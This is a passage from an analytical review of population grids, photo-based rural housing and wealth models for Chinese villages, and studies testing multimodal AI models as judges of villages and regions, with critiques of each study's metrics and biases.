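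Undercounts can also hide gaps in services. If a health service vaccinates 800 of a district's 1,000 children and the grid shows only 800, coverage appears complete and nobody looks for the other 200. *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?*, a simulation in Namibia, describes this kind of risk in urban neighbourhoods too.

Building maps affect planning for programmes that visit every home. *Assessing the impact of building footprint dataset choice for health programme planning* compares four such maps for indoor insecticide spraying in Zambia. A team using a map with 70% recall would plan for 700 of every 1,000 houses and might run out of insecticide before reaching the rest.

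Láng-Ritter and colleagues argue that such errors have probably deprived rural people of services over many years. This is plausible, but they infer it from the size of the bias and don't trace any particular decision to a faulty grid. Grids also don't always understate risk, either in rural areas or in general. *Global population datasets overestimate flood exposure in Sweden* reaches its conclusion by comparing them with the national population register.

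### Better maps and local surveys

Finer building maps improved population estimates in at least one careful test. The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science's *Can satellite maps accurately count people where censuses are missing* describes how estimates based on Google's and Microsoft's building outlines were consistently closer to Colombia's 2018 census than those based on coarser built-up areas. Koebe and colleagues, some of whom worked on that test, still had trouble detecting small settlements in the Amazon forest.

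Another remedy is to fill gaps in one map with data from another. *High-resolution estimates of the US population*, a study of flood risk, started with Overture's buildings and added missing ones from a national inventory. It mentions that Overture misses buildings especially in rural areas. WorldPop now similarly adds Google's and Microsoft's buildings where GHSL missed them. Filling these gaps matters more for WorldPop's new maps than for the version used in the dam study. The new maps place people only in squares with a mapped settlement, so a hamlet that all three sources miss gets no residents.

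Adams and colleagues' program, LandScan Mosaic, addresses uncertainty by repeating the population calculation with different plausible values for each building's use, number of floors and occupancy, which produces a range of estimates. They tried it on flood planning in Iloilo City in the Philippines. The range would be less useful for villages where the map is missing houses, because varying these values doesn't add the missing buildings.

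Local surveys can correct both the census and the building map. WorldPop's *New Ways to Count Populations When the Census Falls Short* (2026) describes "bottom-up" estimates, in which researchers count people in a sample of small areas and use buildings and other satellite data to estimate the rest. Burkina Faso, Mali, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan and Colombia have used such methods. In a simple version, if surveyors count 4,000 people in an area where the map shows 700 of 1,000 houses, they get 5.7 people per mapped house. Multiplying the number of mapped houses in other areas by 5.7 makes up for the missing houses, provided the map misses about the same share there.

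That condition is likely to fail where surveyors visit open farmland and the remaining villages are under trees. *Advances in Small Area Population Estimation*, by Lazar, Boo and colleagues, lists buildings hidden by forest canopy among the unsolved problems. Sampling some forest villages separately would give them their own ratio, but a village with no mapped houses would still get an estimate of zero, whatever the ratio.

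## Village photographs: models trained on rural China itself

Researchers connected to Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou have trained models on photographs of Chinese villages instead of using models trained on cities. Their three main studies estimate the quality of houses, the impressions that villages make on people, and the wealth of townships. The models match human ratings and survey answers fairly well, but the wealth model's test used places close to its training data. The wealth index also counts air conditioning and summer electricity bills as signs of wealth, so it probably makes cold regions look poorer than they are.

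### What international data leaves out

Many satellite wealth maps come from models trained on DHS household surveys, but the DHS Program's list of 363 surveys includes none for China.

A global map could still include China by using a model trained elsewhere. In *Microestimates of wealth for all low- and middle-income countries* (2022), Chi, Fang and colleagues trained a model on surveys of 66,819 villages and neighbourhoods in 56 countries, then estimated wealth for squares 2.4 kilometres wide across 135 countries. They took the 135 from the World Bank's 2018 list of low- and middle-income countries, when China was a middle-income country. The version Meta released, the *Relative Wealth Index*, covers nearly 100 countries.

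Any estimate for China from this model would be doubtful. Chi and colleagues found larger errors far from surveyed areas, and models trained in one country worked best in its neighbours. Five of the ten most useful inputs describe phone and internet connections, and much of that information comes from Facebook users. Facebook is blocked in China, so these inputs would be sparse or misleading there.

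China has a census and household surveys, but figures for single villages can be hard to get. *Satellite-aided survey sampling and implementation in low- and middle-income contexts* (2015) describes preparations for a survey in the north-western province of Gansu. The only administrative source available was a register of village and township names, without populations or locations. The survey's organiser had to look up 1,736 townships and villages in Google Maps by hand.

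### Scoring houses

The Guangzhou group collects pictures through a small program inside the messaging app WeChat. *Beyond surveys* calls the platform Village Photo, while the housing study calls it Rural Image Clap, apparently another translation of the same name. People upload phone pictures of houses, fields, ponds and roads, and other users can score the houses.

For *Combining deep learning and crowd-sourcing images to predict housing quality*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2022) selected 15,699 pictures of rural houses in 83 counties and recruited 350 volunteers to mark the houses from 1 to 10. Each picture received at least 15 marks, and 22.6 on average. The researchers suggested that volunteers consider whether the walls looked safe and attractive, whether the roof, doors and windows were beautiful or had a local style, and whether the house had extras such as balconies, parking or air conditioning.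 They also asked whether the volunteers would like to live there. The marks therefore combine a house's condition and equipment with the rater's taste.

A picture's score is the average of its marks:

score = 1 × (share of raters who chose 1) + 2 × (share who chose 2) + … + 10 × (share who chose 10)

The model outputs all ten shares, which could show where people disagree. If half the raters choose 4 and half choose 8, the score is 6, the same as if everyone had chosen 6. But the training formula in the journal version compares only the averages, so it doesn't train the model to get the shares right. The formula in Xu and colleagues' earlier preprint compares each share separately, so it would be better for studying disagreement.

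On test pictures, the model had an R-squared of 0.76, compared with 0.60 and 0.53 for two older networks. Its typical error was about 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues say it can separate houses that are a point or two apart but not houses within half a point of each other. In the preprint, R-squared rose to 0.90 when they averaged the test pictures' scores by county, because averaging partly cancels random errors. The published shares of pictures for training, validation and testing add up to 110%, so either a share is wrong or some pictures were used in more than one set.

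The team then used the model to score 50,000 new pictures, five from each of 10,000 villages. Houses south of the Qinling Mountains and the Huai River, the usual boundary between northern and southern China, averaged 5.96, and those north of it averaged 5.61. The predictions ranged from 4.0 to 7.8, while the volunteers' scores on a much smaller set had ranged from 3.2 to 8.7. A larger set would normally have a wider range, so the model probably shrinks its scores toward the mean and overrates the worst houses.

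The difference between north and south is smaller than the model's typical error on one picture. Random errors would mostly average out over the thousands of villages on each side, but a prejudice shared by the raters would not. Xu and colleagues warn that if most of the raters were southerners, they may have marked northern houses too low. The team says it invited raters from various regions to reduce this problem, but the preprint doesn't compare their scores by region. Having northerners and southerners score the same houses would show how much of the gap depends on where the raters come from. It would also be useful to know how many of the raters lived in villages.

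### When a good house is not a sign of wealth

Across counties, predicted housing quality had a correlation of about 0.60 with floor space per person, with spending on electricity, and with the share of households earning more than 60,000 yuan a year. Its correlation with average disposable income in rural areas was only 0.33. Xu and colleagues suggest that inequality explains the difference, since an average can hide a wide spread of incomes.

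Families also differ in how much of their money they spend on their houses. The Pearl River Delta is the richest part of Guangdong province, but the province's best rural houses are mainly on the poor Leizhou Peninsula. Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that people from Guangdong like to build tall, well-decorated houses in their home villages to earn the respect of neighbours and relatives. A poverty programme that chose villages by the look of their houses might therefore pass over Leizhou. The scores would be more useful to a programme for repairing houses, since its decisions depend on the houses themselves.

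### Five impressions of a village

Zhu and colleagues used crowdsourced pictures to score the countryside in 118 Chinese cities, which usually administer large rural areas as well as a built-up centre. Their model rates how wealthy, tidy, lively and habitable a place seems. It also rates "terroir", which roughly means local character and is unlike any of the six Place Pulse qualities. A quiet village of old houses could score high on terroir but low on wealth and liveliness.

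The model's accuracy averaged 75% over the five qualities and exceeded 80% for "wealthy", so it averaged below 74% over the other four. How good these figures are depends on the task, because guessing would be right half the time in a choice between two pictures but only about a fifth of the time in a choice among five equally common levels.

Zhu and colleagues also found that impressions follow economic conditions closely in eastern China, while in the west they depend more on infrastructure and social development. If so, a model trained mostly on eastern villages might misjudge western ones even though all its pictures were rural.

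### From photographs to township wealth

*Beyond surveys* combines photographs with survey answers to estimate wealth in townships, the level of government between the county and the village. The labels come from about 180,000 questionnaires, which villagers in 1,678 townships completed for a national evaluation of rural construction in 2022. The researchers used the answers to calculate 13 measures for each township. Ten concern the house and its facilities, such as the number of floors, flush toilets and broadband. The others are income, car ownership and the monthly electricity bill in summer.

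The researchers used principal component analysis to combine the 13 measures into one index. This method looks for the weighted sum

index = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃

that varies most from one township to another, where each x is a measure and each w its weight. Measures that rise and fall together get large weights. The resulting index captured 44% of the total variation. Nothing in the calculation identifies it as wealth. *Beyond surveys* interprets it that way on the assumption that wealth is the main reason why the measures differ between townships.

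A random forest then predicted the index from features of about 100,000 photographs and a satellite-based map of rural buildings. The photographs supplied the number of floors, the type of outside wall, a housing-quality score, and how often air conditioners, cars and motorcycles appeared. The building map supplied the number, size and age of houses.

The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the index (an R-squared of about 0.72). W X (2025), who posted the finished figures online as *wealth_index_of_towns_and_counties*, gives 71%. The correlations for single measures were 0.89 for the number of floors, 0.81 for summer electricity bills and 0.66 for income.

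Photographs of houses unsurprisingly predict an index made mostly of answers about houses. Income is a harder test, and the model explains about 44% of its variation between townships. The figure may be low partly because people chose an income bracket on the questionnaire, which loses detail. A house also reflects many years of earnings, so it may be a poor guide to what a family earned last year. A programme that defines poverty by income should judge the model by its income result of 0.66.

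### Villages without enough photographs

The researchers next applied the model to 1.85 million photographs from 30,667 townships, about 75% of all townships in China. The other roughly 10,000 have no estimate. If they are mainly remote places that few people photograph, the map may be missing some of the poorest parts of the country.

Coverage is also thin within the mapped townships. The photographs come from 185,000 villages, or about six per township, while *Beyond surveys* puts the average township at more than 20 villages. If photographers mostly visited villages near the main road, a township could look richer than it is.

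Each village has only about five photographs of houses. If a quarter of the houses in a village have an air conditioner, there is about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) that five randomly chosen houses include none and the village appears to have no air conditioning. The researchers therefore report results for townships, not villages. Averaging over a township reduces the sampling error, but it also hides a poor village among richer ones.

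About 62% of households reported owning a car, but only 14% of the photographs show one. The survey figure probably includes cars that family members use in distant cities, and many other cars would be out when somebody took the picture. The share of photographs showing a car also depends on how photographers frame the scene. The national map uses a different collection of photographs from the training set, so if its pictures show less of the road, the model would find fewer cars in equally rich townships.

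### Tested among neighbours

To test the wealth model, the researchers randomly divided the 1,678 townships into ten groups, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each group. The townships belong to only 124 counties, an average of between 13 and 14 per county, so a test township would usually have about 11 others from its own county in the training data, which makes the test easier.

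Predictions for the published map are harder to make, because nearly 95% of its townships had no questionnaires and many are in counties where nobody completed one. Chi and colleagues show that a model's measured accuracy can depend on how the data are divided for testing. Their model's average R-squared was 0.56 when the test places lay in a separate part of each country, and as high as 0.70 with other divisions. In their example, a town covers two neighbouring squares, one used for training and one for testing, so a flexible model could learn to recognise the town and memorise its wealth.

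The drop might be smaller for the Chinese model, because it uses only about ten simple features, which would make a particular place harder to recognise. But the relationship between those features and wealth could still differ between provinces, as the houses of Leizhou suggest. The researchers could measure the effect with data they already have by leaving whole counties, and then whole provinces, out of the training set.

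### Air conditioners in cold places

Even a more careful test wouldn't reveal a bias in the index itself. *Beyond surveys* treats air conditioning as a sign of wealth because it is non-essential and expensive to run. That makes sense where summers are hot, but on the Tibetan Plateau or in the far north-east, a rich family may have little use for an air conditioner and pay a small electricity bill in July. None of the 13 measures covers heating, so the index leaves out what that family spends to keep warm in January.

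The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Cooling equipment has a correlation of 0.82 with the index, and summer electricity bills have one of 0.81. Assuming the researchers put all the measures on a common scale, as is usual, and scaled the index to a standard deviation of 1, the weight of each measure is

weight = correlation with the index / sum of the squared correlations of all 13 measures

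The denominator is 13 × 0.44, or 5.72, so each of the two weights is about 0.14. If cool summers put a township one standard deviation below average on both measures, its index falls by about 0.28, or by about 0.57 if they put it two standard deviations below.

Whether that is large depends on how much regions differ. The table compares the two sides of the Hu Line, which runs from the north-east of China to the south-west. Most of the population lives east of the line, and the Tibetan Plateau is to the west.

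| Township average | East of the line | West of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth index | 0.07 | −0.99 |
| Air-conditioning rate | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Share of photographs showing a car | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Number of floors | 1.63 | 1.29 |
| Share of houses with tiled walls | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Housing quality | 5.80 | 5.56 |

The gap in the wealth index is 1.06, so a fall of 0.57 would account for a little over half of it. The real effect is probably smaller, because some western families surely lack air conditioning for want of money. The west is also behind on every other measure in the table, so climate is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the air-conditioning rate is nearly 80% lower in the west, while the car rate is only 25% lower. (The rate reaches 8.48 in one township, which is impossible for a share of houses, so it may count air conditioners per house.)

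Other evidence also suggests a bias. *Beyond surveys* finds low wealth in Inner Mongolia, which has very cold winters, yet cars and motorcycles appear more often in photographs from its northern parts. People there may need vehicles more because distances are long. If so, judging their wealth by cars would overstate it, just as judging it by air conditioning understates it. The north-east also has low scores, but most of it lies east of the Hu Line, so the table has little information about it.

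Toilets and bathrooms are harder to classify. Both correlate even more strongly with the index than cooling does, and cold can make them expensive to install because pipes freeze. But a family without an indoor toilet is worse off whatever the reason, while one that doesn't need an air conditioner loses nothing without it, so it seems reasonable to keep toilets in an index of living standards and remove air conditioning.

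The housing scores may have a milder version of the same problem, since the instructions told volunteers to look for air conditioners. In Xu and colleagues' preprint, houses with an air conditioner scored 6.00 and those without scored 5.61. If air conditioners alone caused that 0.39 difference, a 22-percentage-point difference in air conditioning would lower the western housing quality score by about 0.09, roughly a third of the gap in the table. The true share is probably lower, because houses with air conditioners tend to be better in other ways too.

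In an aid programme, the bias would favour cold regions. A township that looks poorer than it is would move up the list for aid, and an equally poor township with hot summers would move down. The researchers could measure the effect by recalculating the index without cooling equipment and summer bills and listing the townships whose rank changes most. They could also check whether cold townships have a lower index than hot ones with the same reported income. The standard DHS questions that Chi and colleagues used avoid this problem because none of the 15 items concerns cooling.

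### Would a city-trained model do worse?

None of the three studies appears to have run a city-trained model on the same villages, so we don't know how much the rural training data helped. The studies also can't measure a gap between town and country because they include no urban places.

The closest test comes from Chongming, a largely rural island district of Shanghai. In *Rural Local Landscape Perception Evaluation*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 2,700 labelled street pictures from Baidu to adapt a network trained on Place Pulse. They kept the layers that extract visual features and retrained only the final layer, which turns those features into ratings. This takes much less computation than training a whole network.

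The model's R-squared was 0.67 for safety, 0.63 for beauty and 0.52 for a sense of belonging, but only 0.25 for attractiveness, 0.24 for vitality and 0.17 for tradition. Gong and colleagues attribute the low scores for tradition and vitality to differences of opinion and a shortage of training pictures. It is less clear that features learned in cities contain too little information about rural tradition. The model predicted belonging fairly well, although that was also a new label, and predicted vitality badly, although it has an equivalent in Place Pulse.

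The model's accuracy for tradition was 79%, though its R-squared was 0.17. A model can therefore put most pictures in the right category and still miss most of the variation between them, so we can't infer from the 75% accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' study how well their model would rank villages that look broadly alike.

Gong and colleagues don't report how the Place Pulse model rated Chongming before they adapted it, so their study can't show what the rural pictures added. A direct comparison would be fairly easy, because Xu and colleagues have put their data and code online. Someone could run a Place Pulse wealth model and the rural model on the same test photographs and compare their rank correlations with the volunteers' scores. A third model, trained on cities and adapted with a few hundred rural pictures, would show what a county with a small budget could achieve. If it did nearly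 as well as the rural model, most of Village Photo's value would come from simply having pictures of the villages, and other countries could manage with far fewer ratings.

### Photographers, residents and companies

It isn't entirely clear who took the photographs. Xu and colleagues describe the platform as a way for villagers to share pictures of their surroundings, but they write in their methods section that investigators took the training pictures during the rural construction evaluation. A villager might photograph the best house on the street, while an investigator looking for shortcomings might choose the worst. If one county relied on villagers and another on investigators, part of the difference between their scores could come from the choice of houses.

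Neither *Beyond surveys* nor the methods section of the housing study mentions asking residents for permission to photograph their homes, though the teams may have done so. A picture with coordinates and a quality score can reveal a family's circumstances to anyone who has the file. Makers of wealth maps often guard against this. The DHS shifts the published location of each survey cluster, and Chi and colleagues merge squares with ten or fewer residents into larger ones. Publishing only township averages, as W X does, gives similar protection. Researchers who share the photographs should at least remove the exact coordinates.

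Some of the authors also have ties to companies. *Beyond surveys* lists Sannong Data, a Guangzhou company, as the affiliation of its first author, Weipan Xu. The housing study lists Augur Intelligence Technology, also in Guangzhou, among its authors' affiliations, and credits its printed photographs to a local planning and design firm. A company that works with such data may benefit if governments trust the models. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but a test by researchers without such ties would be valuable. They could start by comparing the township figures that W X released with summer temperatures and official rural incomes.

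## General-purpose AI models as judges of villages and regions

Instead of training a special model on village photographs, researchers can use a multimodal model, which accepts both pictures and text. They describe in words what to look for and do not need any new labels. Researchers have tried this on Chinese villages and on regions around the world. One method ranked villages in roughly the same order as a team of experts, but the test covered only 20 villages. None of the studies in this section reports urban and rural errors separately.

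### Ranking villages from drone pictures

Deng and colleagues used a small open model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5, to rank the 1,766 villages in their collection of drone images by how liveable they looked. Scoring each village separately didn't work, because the model applied its own standards and the scores weren't comparable. When it compared two pictures, it often confused the left one with the right one.

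Their method, VLCR, therefore starts by having the model write a description of each picture, which later helps it keep the two villages apart. The model then compares two pictures side by side, using criteria based on expert knowledge:

| Signs of a liveable village | Weight |
|---|---|
| Row houses of two or more storeys, with clean, uniform walls and often a modern style | 20% |
| Buildings that follow the terrain, clear water and flourishing farmland | 20% |
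| Clean, undamaged, hard-surfaced roads that cars can use | 20% |
| Many new houses and undamaged walls | 20% |
| Fresh paint and tasteful decoration | 10% |
| An orderly layout | 10% |

The model judges each pair twice. If the answers differ, it judges the pair a third time and the majority wins.

Comparing every village with every other would take about 1.56 million comparisons. VLCR instead starts with 20 villages in a fixed order and inserts the others one at a time by binary search. It compares each new village with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until it finds the new village's place. The whole ranking took 16,741 comparisons, about 1% of the possible pairs.

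However, one wrong answer can move a village a long way. Suppose a new village belongs in 900th place but wrongly beats the village in 500th. The program next compares it with the village in 499th. If the new village loses, as it should, the program inserts it at 500 and stops. Deng and colleagues also use TrueSkill, the rating system used for Place Pulse, to calculate scores from all the comparisons, which can partly correct such mistakes.

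### Agreement with the experts

To test the method, scholars of geography, planning and landscape design jointly ranked 20 villages from across China. Deng and colleagues compared this ranking with those of several models, using Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each village is out of position. The published scores match

score = 1 − (total places out of position) / 200

where 200 is the largest possible total for 20 villages. A random order would score about 0.33 on average, so the scores look more impressive than they are. The last two columns below follow from the published rankings.

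| Model | Score | Average places out | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCR, best run | 0.74 | 2.6 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 Vision | 0.65 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.63 | 3.7 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.56 | 4.4 | 0.53 |
| MiniCPM without VLCR | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.41 |

VLCR's lead over the commercial models is doubtful. Deng and colleagues ran VLCR three times and got scores of 0.74, 0.62 and 0.64. The average, 0.67, is about the same as GPT-4 Vision's score. Two villages, Wangjia and Dishuiya, account for a third of GPT-4 Vision's total error. For the other 18 villages, its rankings were off by a total of 47 positions, compared with 45 for VLCR's best run.

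The commercial models also had a different task. They ranked pictures in batches of ten, apparently without the written descriptions or the paired comparisons, and the researchers then combined five batches into one ranking. The models might have done better with VLCR's procedure.

The evidence that the procedure helps weak models is better. With VLCR, MiniCPM's score rose from 0.47 to at least 0.62. The same strategy raised the score of another open model, Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT, from 0.19 to 0.51. A random order would usually score higher than 0.19. A county government could also run MiniCPM on its own computers, since the researchers needed only two consumer graphics cards.

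The figure of 0.74 is hard to judge without knowing how well the experts agreed with each other, which can't be worked out from the one joint ranking they produced. The best run is about as good as another expert if two experts working separately would typically reach 0.75, but much worse if they would reach 0.95.

### Scenery or houses

Deng and colleagues think the general models gave too much weight to attractive scenery and too little to housing and roads. Their main example is Hunan, a village in Henan province with pleasant surroundings but poor houses and roads. They say the commercial models generally rated it as highly liveable.

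The rankings only weakly support this. The experts put Hunan Village 9th, GPT-4 Vision put it 8th and Gemini 10th, so only Claude, which put it 3rd, clearly overrated it. The contrasting example is Tounian in Sichuan, which has new houses and large public buildings. The experts ranked it 6th. GPT-4 Vision and Claude both ranked it 5th, closer than VLCR, which ranked it 9th. Some models may well favour scenery, but testing this would require many pairs of villages with similar surroundings and different housing, and many with similar housing and different surroundings.

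VLCR's criteria also have a bias, though a deliberate one. Half the weight goes to the style, newness and decoration of houses. A village of scattered farmhouses on a hillside would lose points for lacking row houses and an orderly layout, even if its residents like living there. Under the instructions, however, a village of old buildings isn't necessarily worse if they are in good repair. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria leave out heritage, local character and residents' satisfaction.

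On the national map, the average village scored 46.3. The average was 64.9 in Zhejiang and 59.0 in Jiangsu, while Tangyuan County, in the far north-east, scored 22.6. As a check, Deng and colleagues ran a regression on about 90 counties. Temperature and terrain alone explained 25% of the variation in scores, and adding public spending, village income and household income raised this to 44%. By their figures, a county with an average temperature of 4°C would score about 12 points lower than one at 14°C with the same terrain, spending and incomes.

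They attribute the low north-eastern scores to the cold, but a photograph doesn't show temperature. The model must be responding to something visible, such as bare fields or single-storey houses. A low house that is easy to heat may be the better choice in a cold place, so the ranking may have the same problem as the township wealth index, which counted air conditioners. The regression can't rule this out, because new houses score higher under the criteria and richer counties have more of them. The scores would therefore rise with income whether or not they measured liveability well.

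### Geographic bias before pictures

Some of the early research on bias in general-purpose models used only text. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, define geographic bias as systematic error in predictions about places. They gave five language models the coordinates, address and nearby place names of 2,000 locations and asked for ratings from 0.0 to 9.9. For population density, the best rank correlation with real data was high, at 0.84, but the models tended to rank places in Africa and India too low.

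The researchers also asked about qualities for which there is no sensible answer by location, such as residents' intelligence or morality. The ratings rose with infant survival, which stands in for living standards, with a rank correlation of up to 0.70. To compare models, they calculated

bias score = rank correlation with infant survival × average deviation of the ratings × (share of questions answered)²

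A model could therefore lower its score by giving every place the same rating or by refusing to answer. Gemini Pro averaged 0.54 across five such qualities, and GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.10.

Manvi and colleagues suggest testing for a bias toward cities by replacing infant survival with population density, but they don't report the resulting score. They report that infant mortality predicted the ratings better than population density, built-up area or night-time light. This suggests that the bias is related more to poverty than to rurality, at least across large regions, but it doesn't show how the models would rate a village and a town in the same district. A later text-only study, *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), uses 100 neutral questions that force a choice between regions.

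Models that accept images can also default to famous places. *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the geolocation study described with the photo collections, tested GPT-4o on street pictures from ten Nigerian cities. The model answered "Lagos" 131 times out of 300, although Lagos was the correct answer only 30 times, and it never named Nnewi or Uyo. A model trained on little data about a village could similarly treat it as a typical place in its country.

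### Urban-R1: rewarding accurate answers

In *Urban-R1*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce geographic bias by training an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 6,000 examples. The model receives a satellite image of a region with its coordinates, address and nearby place names, and estimates the region's population, carbon emissions, economic output, poverty or house prices on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9.

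The usual approach, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce the correct answers. Urban-R1 uses reinforcement learning instead. For each region, the model produces several answers with reasoning, and a program rewards each one for being close to the truth and in the right format. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

advantage = (its reward − average reward for that region) / standard deviation of those rewards

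Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the best answer has an advantage of 1.34 and the worst has one of −1.34. Training encourages the reasoning that led to the best answer and discourages the reasoning that led to the worst. A further term keeps the model close to the original.

The table gives rank correlations for regions kept out of training.

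| Indicator | GPT-4o | Qwen, supervised | Urban-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | 0.728 | 0.691 | 0.839 |
| Poverty | 0.630 | 0.808 | 0.915 |
| Population | 0.899 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| Economic output | 0.734 | 0.738 | 0.833 |
| House prices | −0.009 | 0.363 | 0.765 |

Urban-R1 is the most accurate on every indicator, though only barely on population. It is less clear that the model is also less biased. Wang and colleagues define bias as a systematic departure from the real geographic pattern, such as GPT-4o's tendency to overestimate economic output in Europe and underestimate it in Africa. But they measure bias only by rank correlation, which can be perfect even if a model overestimates every village and underestimates every city.

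Nothing in the reward promotes equal accuracy across regions either. The "groups" in the method are different answers about one region, not different kinds of place. Consistent with this, the average correlation over the five indicators was about 0.03 lower in new regions than in familiar ones, both for Urban-R1 and for the supervised Qwen model. Urban-R1 was already ahead in the familiar regions, so reinforcement learning seems to have improved accuracy generally without making the model transfer better to new regions. However, another supervised model, InternVL2.5-4B, transferred badly on economic output, where its correlation fell from 0.800 in familiar regions to 0.028 in new ones.

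In familiar regions, estimates of four of the five indicators relied mainly on the satellite picture, which is encouraging for places with little written about them. Removing the coordinates and place names lowered R-squared by less than 0.08 for these four, while removing the picture lowered it by 0.20 to 0.54. Estimates of the fifth, house prices, depended heavily on the text, but the price data came only from New York, Melbourne and Singapore.

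*CityLens* (2025) tested 17 general-purpose AI models on predicting social and economic indicators from satellite and street-view images, and found that accurate prediction across regions was still a major challenge.

### SDGBiasBench: guesses without evidence

Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) use "bias" in yet another sense in *SDGBiasBench*. Their benchmark has 500,000 multiple-choice questions and 50,000 numerical ones about health, services, education and other subjects of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The data come largely from the DHS surveys. A question about child malnutrition, for instance, may come with satellite and street pictures and survey figures such as the area's sanitation index.

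The paper tests for two kinds of bias. The first is a tendency to favour optimistic, middling or pessimistic answers when the model is given only the question. LLaVA-v1.5-7B gave overwhelmingly optimistic answers about services and education, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave mostly pessimistic ones about health and services. The paper describes InstructBLIP-7B as favouring the middle answer, but in a check reported in the supplement, the model chose the optimistic answer 56% of the time.

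Lin and colleagues expect an unbiased model to choose each of three answers about equally often. That seems too strict, because the three answers aren't correct equally often. In the health questions, the middle option is correct 43% of the time, so a model with no other information would be right most often by always choosing it.

The second bias is that models rely on the survey figures and neglect the pictures. Once a model had the figures, adding pictures usually changed little and sometimes lowered accuracy. Neglecting the pictures may be partly sensible, because the DHS shifts the published positions of its survey clusters, so a rural picture may show the wrong place.

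GPT-4o answered 61% of questions correctly with the full set of survey figures and 47% with none. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 62% to 44%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 56% to 42%. Always choosing the middle option would give about 40%, so these models would do only slightly better than that for villages with no survey data.

The proposed remedy, CADE, needs no retraining. It runs the model with the question alone, with the figures, with the pictures, and with everything. If the model is confident when it has everything, CADE keeps that answer. Otherwise it gives each option

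score = log(picture probability) − α × log(figures probability) − β × log(question-only probability)

The picture probability combines the two runs that include pictures. α rises when the pictures and figures disagree, and β controls the penalty for answers the model would guess anyway. The option with the highest score becomes the answer.

CADE raised LLaVA-v1.5-7B's average accuracy from 28% to 53% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 54% to 65%, but InternVL3-2B's only from 50% to 52%. CADE can also overcorrect. Suppose the picture, figures and question-only probabilities are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 for "poor", and 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30 for "not poor". With α and β at 1, the scores depend on the picture probability divided by the product of the other two, which is 1.31 for "poor" and 3.75 for "not poor". CADE would choose "not poor" although all three probabilities are higher for "poor".

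Carefully chosen settings reduce this risk, but finding them requires labelled questions. Lin and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of settings, so the gains might be smaller in a country without survey answers to tune on. CADE also needs a probability for every option, which companies usually don't provide for their closed models.

### Comparing models with people

*Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025) compared seven models with twelve people from seven community organisations in Montreal. The participants described 100 street scenes, half of them photographs and half computer-generated, on 30 points ranging from vegetation and seating to overall impression. Where people could choose several labels, Mushkani measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is calculated the same way as IoU but counts chosen labels instead of pixels.

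Averaged over all 30 points, Claude Sonnet scored 0.31, GPT-4.1 0.27 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.25. The models did best on visible things such as vegetation, the presence of people and the layout of a space, and scored close to zero on sustainability and cultural elements. They tended to score higher where the participants agreed more with each other. A low score on an impression can therefore mean either that the model is wrong or that the participants had no shared opinion for it to match.

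The human standard is rather weak. Each scene had one to three raters, and a label counted as the consensus if at least half of them chose it. When there were two raters, a model could lose points for not matching a label that only one of them chose.

*Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (Mushkani, 2026) uses the same data to argue that disagreement is a finding and should not be averaged away. Mushkani recommends publishing human agreement beside each model score, along with how often people and models declined to answer. Mushkani also recommends letting affected communities challenge the categories and publishing each revision as a new version of the test.

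Models answered "not applicable" to the question about overall impression more often than people did. The 2025 paper treats this as a sign that models approach such questions differently from people. But the 2026 paper points out that models were told to use "not applicable" when uncertain, while people had a separate "cannot judge" option. Some of the difference may therefore come from the instructions and answer options.

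Publishing disagreement has a drawback for a programme that must choose ten villages, because it needs a single list. The programme could still compare the lists from different groups of raters. If the same eight villages appear on every list, the disagreement affects only the last two choices. For Chinese villages, this would mean asking residents, officials and planners to rank the same pictures separately, which would also show how much the row-house criteria reflect planners' taste.

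### What a test of villages would need

The research described here doesn't show whether general-purpose models judge villages worse than cities. Deng and colleagues tested only villages, Mushkani tested only one city, and Urban-R1 compares familiar regions with new ones. In the geolocation study, the models named the right city for 52.4% of pictures from cities with more than 10 million people and 38.5% of pictures from less populous cities, but even those cities are very large. Huang and colleagues also write that models often place rural-looking scenes in developing countries. They support this only with examples, and in one of them the model mistook Madrid for Seville, which is also in Spain.

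*SatBLIP* (2026), which proposes a model for describing rural areas from satellite images, notes that models trained on ordinary captioned photographs are less effective on satellite images. General-purpose models may therefore have difficulty judging rural areas from these images. But cities might be harder in some tasks, as they were for several of the satellite wealth maps, so any gap could favor either urban or rural areas.

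SDGBiasBench could provide a first answer with little extra work, because its survey data already mark each place as urban or rural. Researchers could give the models only the pictures, without that label, and compare accuracy in the two groups. They should also check whether the models rate villages too high or too low, since the two groups could have equal accuracy but errors in opposite directions. Because the shifted positions make rural pictures less reliable, a fair test would need some places with exact locations.

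Such a test should use current models. Those in the village study date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest in the Montreal study, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable and may make fewer mistakes about roads and roofs. It is less clear whether their judgments of what makes a village pleasant to live in would be closer to those of villagers.
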